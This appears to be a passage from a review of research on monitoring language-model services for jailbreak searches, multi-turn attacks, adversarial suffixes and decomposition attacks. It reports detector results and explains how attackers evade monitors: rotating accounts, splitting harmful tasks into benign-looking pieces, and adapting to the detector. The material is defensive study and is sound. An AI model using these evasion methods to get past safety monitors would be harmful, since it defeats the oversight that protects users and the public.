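The prompts in a jailbreak search should be easier to group than the pieces of a split task, because they are versions of one prompt and the pieces may have little in common. The attacker also needs only one version to succeed, rather than answers to every piece. The results for split tasks don't establish how early a monitor would detect a search.

In the two-month exercise, six testers made more than 100,000 attacks on the monitor over 2,985 sessions. Some testers tried ordinary jailbreaks, which they reused with small changes under new user names. The monitor flagged these more often as related activity built up in other sessions. The flagging rate also rose with the amount of text in a single conversation, but only up to about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

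The exercise also exposed two faults in the clustering. Related requests could spread across neighbouring clusters, none of which gathered enough evidence for a review. Ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster for too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to consult several related clusters at once and to show the second model only the most suspicious requests.

Sabolić and colleagues tested a version of this monitor against jailbreak searches. It cut the success rate of one unmodified search from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%, but attackers who adapted to the monitor regained high success rates.

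### Alarms within one conversation

Some attackers lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns of one conversation, and each turn looks fairly harmless. All the evidence is in that conversation, but a defender has only a few turns to act on it.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures lead time as the number of turns from the first alarm to the first harmful answer. Its detector feeds the conversation to a language model and converts the model's internal activity into a risk score for each turn. A CUSUM rule subtracts the benign average from each score and adds up the results. When the total is high but still below the threshold, a small network simulates how the conversation might continue. It runs eight three-turn continuations with messages typical of attackers and eight with benign messages. If the attack messages raise the total much more than the benign ones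 do, the detector raises the alarm without waiting for the next turn.

On three sets of test conversations, the alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the harmful answer, with false positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. Five detectors that evaluated each turn separately raised the alarm an average of 0.07 to 0.89 turns after the harmful answer, with higher false positive rates of 11.5% to 23.8%.

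Adding up evidence across turns doesn't help if an attacker splits a request into ordinary questions, which can keep every score in the benign range. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (*Breaking the Assumptions*, 2026) also applied CUSUM to conversations, using jailbreaks from public sources against six open-weight models. Their monitor raised an alarm in only 12.11% of the successful attacks. Yan and colleagues may have done better because their detector uses the model's internal activity and was trained on conversations from the same collections as the test.

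### Alarms within one prompt

CUSUM can also run over the tokens of a single prompt. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses it to find adversarial suffixes, which are passages that an algorithm optimises and adds to the end of a harmful request to get the model to answer it. Early suffixes were often gibberish, which made them easy to spot, but newer algorithms produce fluent text.

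The detector measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. This uncertainty is the entropy

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v)$$

where p_t(v) is the probability the model gives to token v at position t. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if it considers two tokens equally likely. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that ordinary requests have entropies much like those of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before every request. Optimised suffixes often raise the entropy and keep it high.

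The detector therefore takes the median entropy of the system prompt as its baseline. It subtracts this from the entropy at each token of the user's prompt, divides by a measure of the usual spread, and adds up the results with the CUSUM rule. In this made-up example, the baseline is 2.0, the spread is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 5:

| Token | Part of the prompt | Entropy | Standardised entropy | Running total |
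| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | request | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | request | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | request | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | suffix | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | suffix | 3.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 6 | suffix | 2.6 | 1.2 | 5.8 |

The alarm comes at token 6, the third token of the suffix. The detector also estimates that the suffix began right after the total was last zero. Here that was token 2, so the estimate is token 3, one token too early.

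Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five kinds of attack and 1,012 benign prompts. They chose benign prompts that were, on the whole, as hard for the model to predict as the fluent attacks, so a simple check for hard-to-predict text would fail. On LLaMA-2-7B, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.82. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect detector scores 1. With equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, flagging everything would score 0.67. The best detector that looked for hard-to-predict text within a short window scored 0.74.

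Of the prompts that set off an alarm, 79.6% were attacks in which the alarm came inside the suffix, and 20.4% were benign. No alarm came before a suffix began. Based on these shares and the F1 score, the detector caught about 84% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 22% of the benign prompts. That false alarm rate is far too high for automatic refusals, although the benign prompts were unusually difficult. The researchers also propose using the detector to decide which prompts a slower safety model should check.

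Accumulation seems to matter more than the choice of entropy, since F1 rose to 0.87 when Alshaalan and Rodrigues instead applied CUSUM to how surprising each token was. They don't claim that CUSUM is optimal, because neighbouring tokens depend on each other and entropy is not a true log-likelihood ratio. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which a company has for its own model but may not get for someone else's. The method did no better than the short-window detector against kinds of attack that were not used to set the threshold.

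An alarm partway through a prompt can stop the model from answering, but it doesn't show that the search is still running. The service receives the whole prompt at once, and the attacker may already have finished the search on a private copy of the model, as with images. The test prompts all contained finished suffixes, so the results don't show whether the detector would recognise the unfinished ones produced earlier in a search.

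### Requests from accounts that cannot be linked

The cluster monitor compares requests across accounts, but it can't identify who receives the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters for split tasks. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of code, and the three pieces together make a harmful program. The accounts may belong to one attacker who will combine the pieces, or to three strangers with harmless projects. If the requests, accounts and timing are the same in both cases, any monitor that relies on them will treat both cases alike, so it must either refuse three innocent users or let the attack through.

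This problem would remain even if the monitor understood the requests better. Suppose that for each piece of code, nine ordinary users send requests that look no different from the attacker's. A monitor can stop the attack by refusing all ten requests for one piece, but this turns away the nine ordinary users too. If it does this half the time, it stops half the attacks and turns away 4.5 ordinary users on average. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that no monitor can do better under these conditions, even if it knows exactly what each request provides.

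The experiment covered ten policies, including one with no defence, and used 91 programming tasks and 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces of code. A policy could refuse at most 1% of those benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. A monitor modelled on Brown and colleagues' design separated requests for the relevant code from unrelated traffic well, with an AUROC of 0.97. But its AUROC for telling the attacker's requests from benign requests for the same code was 0.50, no better than guessing. Within the refusal limits, it blocked nothing and every attack succeeded.

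An idealised policy with perfect information about which piece each request would provide did little better. When it combined all users' requests, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of the benign requests for the same code. When it tracked each account separately, an attacker who used a new account for every request always succeeded.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same first author, reports a more favourable result. Its monitor uses no account information. One of the monitor's two encoders learns to place the pieces of a harmful task close together even when their topics differ, and the other helps prevent false alarms about ordinary users who discuss the same topic. The monitor caught more than 76% of harmful tasks with a false positive rate below 0.2%. In the later study's tests, however, it blocked nothing within the limits. The later study chose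 benign requests that asked for exactly the same code as the attacker did, which probably explains much of the difference.

Account history can help if ordinary users keep their accounts and attackers use new ones. In the most favourable case Sun, Zhao and colleagues examined, an ideal monitor stopped every attack while refusing 0.8% of benign requests for the same code, but only when the attacker had one attempt at each piece. With two attempts, 37% of attacks succeeded, and with sixteen, 92% did. The researchers suggest adding evidence or costs that an attacker can't easily avoid, such as reliable identity checks or payment for each new account, though these also make the service less private and harder to use.

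The proof applies less directly to a search that refines one jailbreak. It assumes that ordinary users make the same requests as the attacker, but few ordinary users send hundreds of versions of a prompt that the system keeps refusing. A monitor could refuse all of those versions without determining whether one person or fifty had sent them. It would need to link the accounts only if the defender also wanted to ban the attacker.
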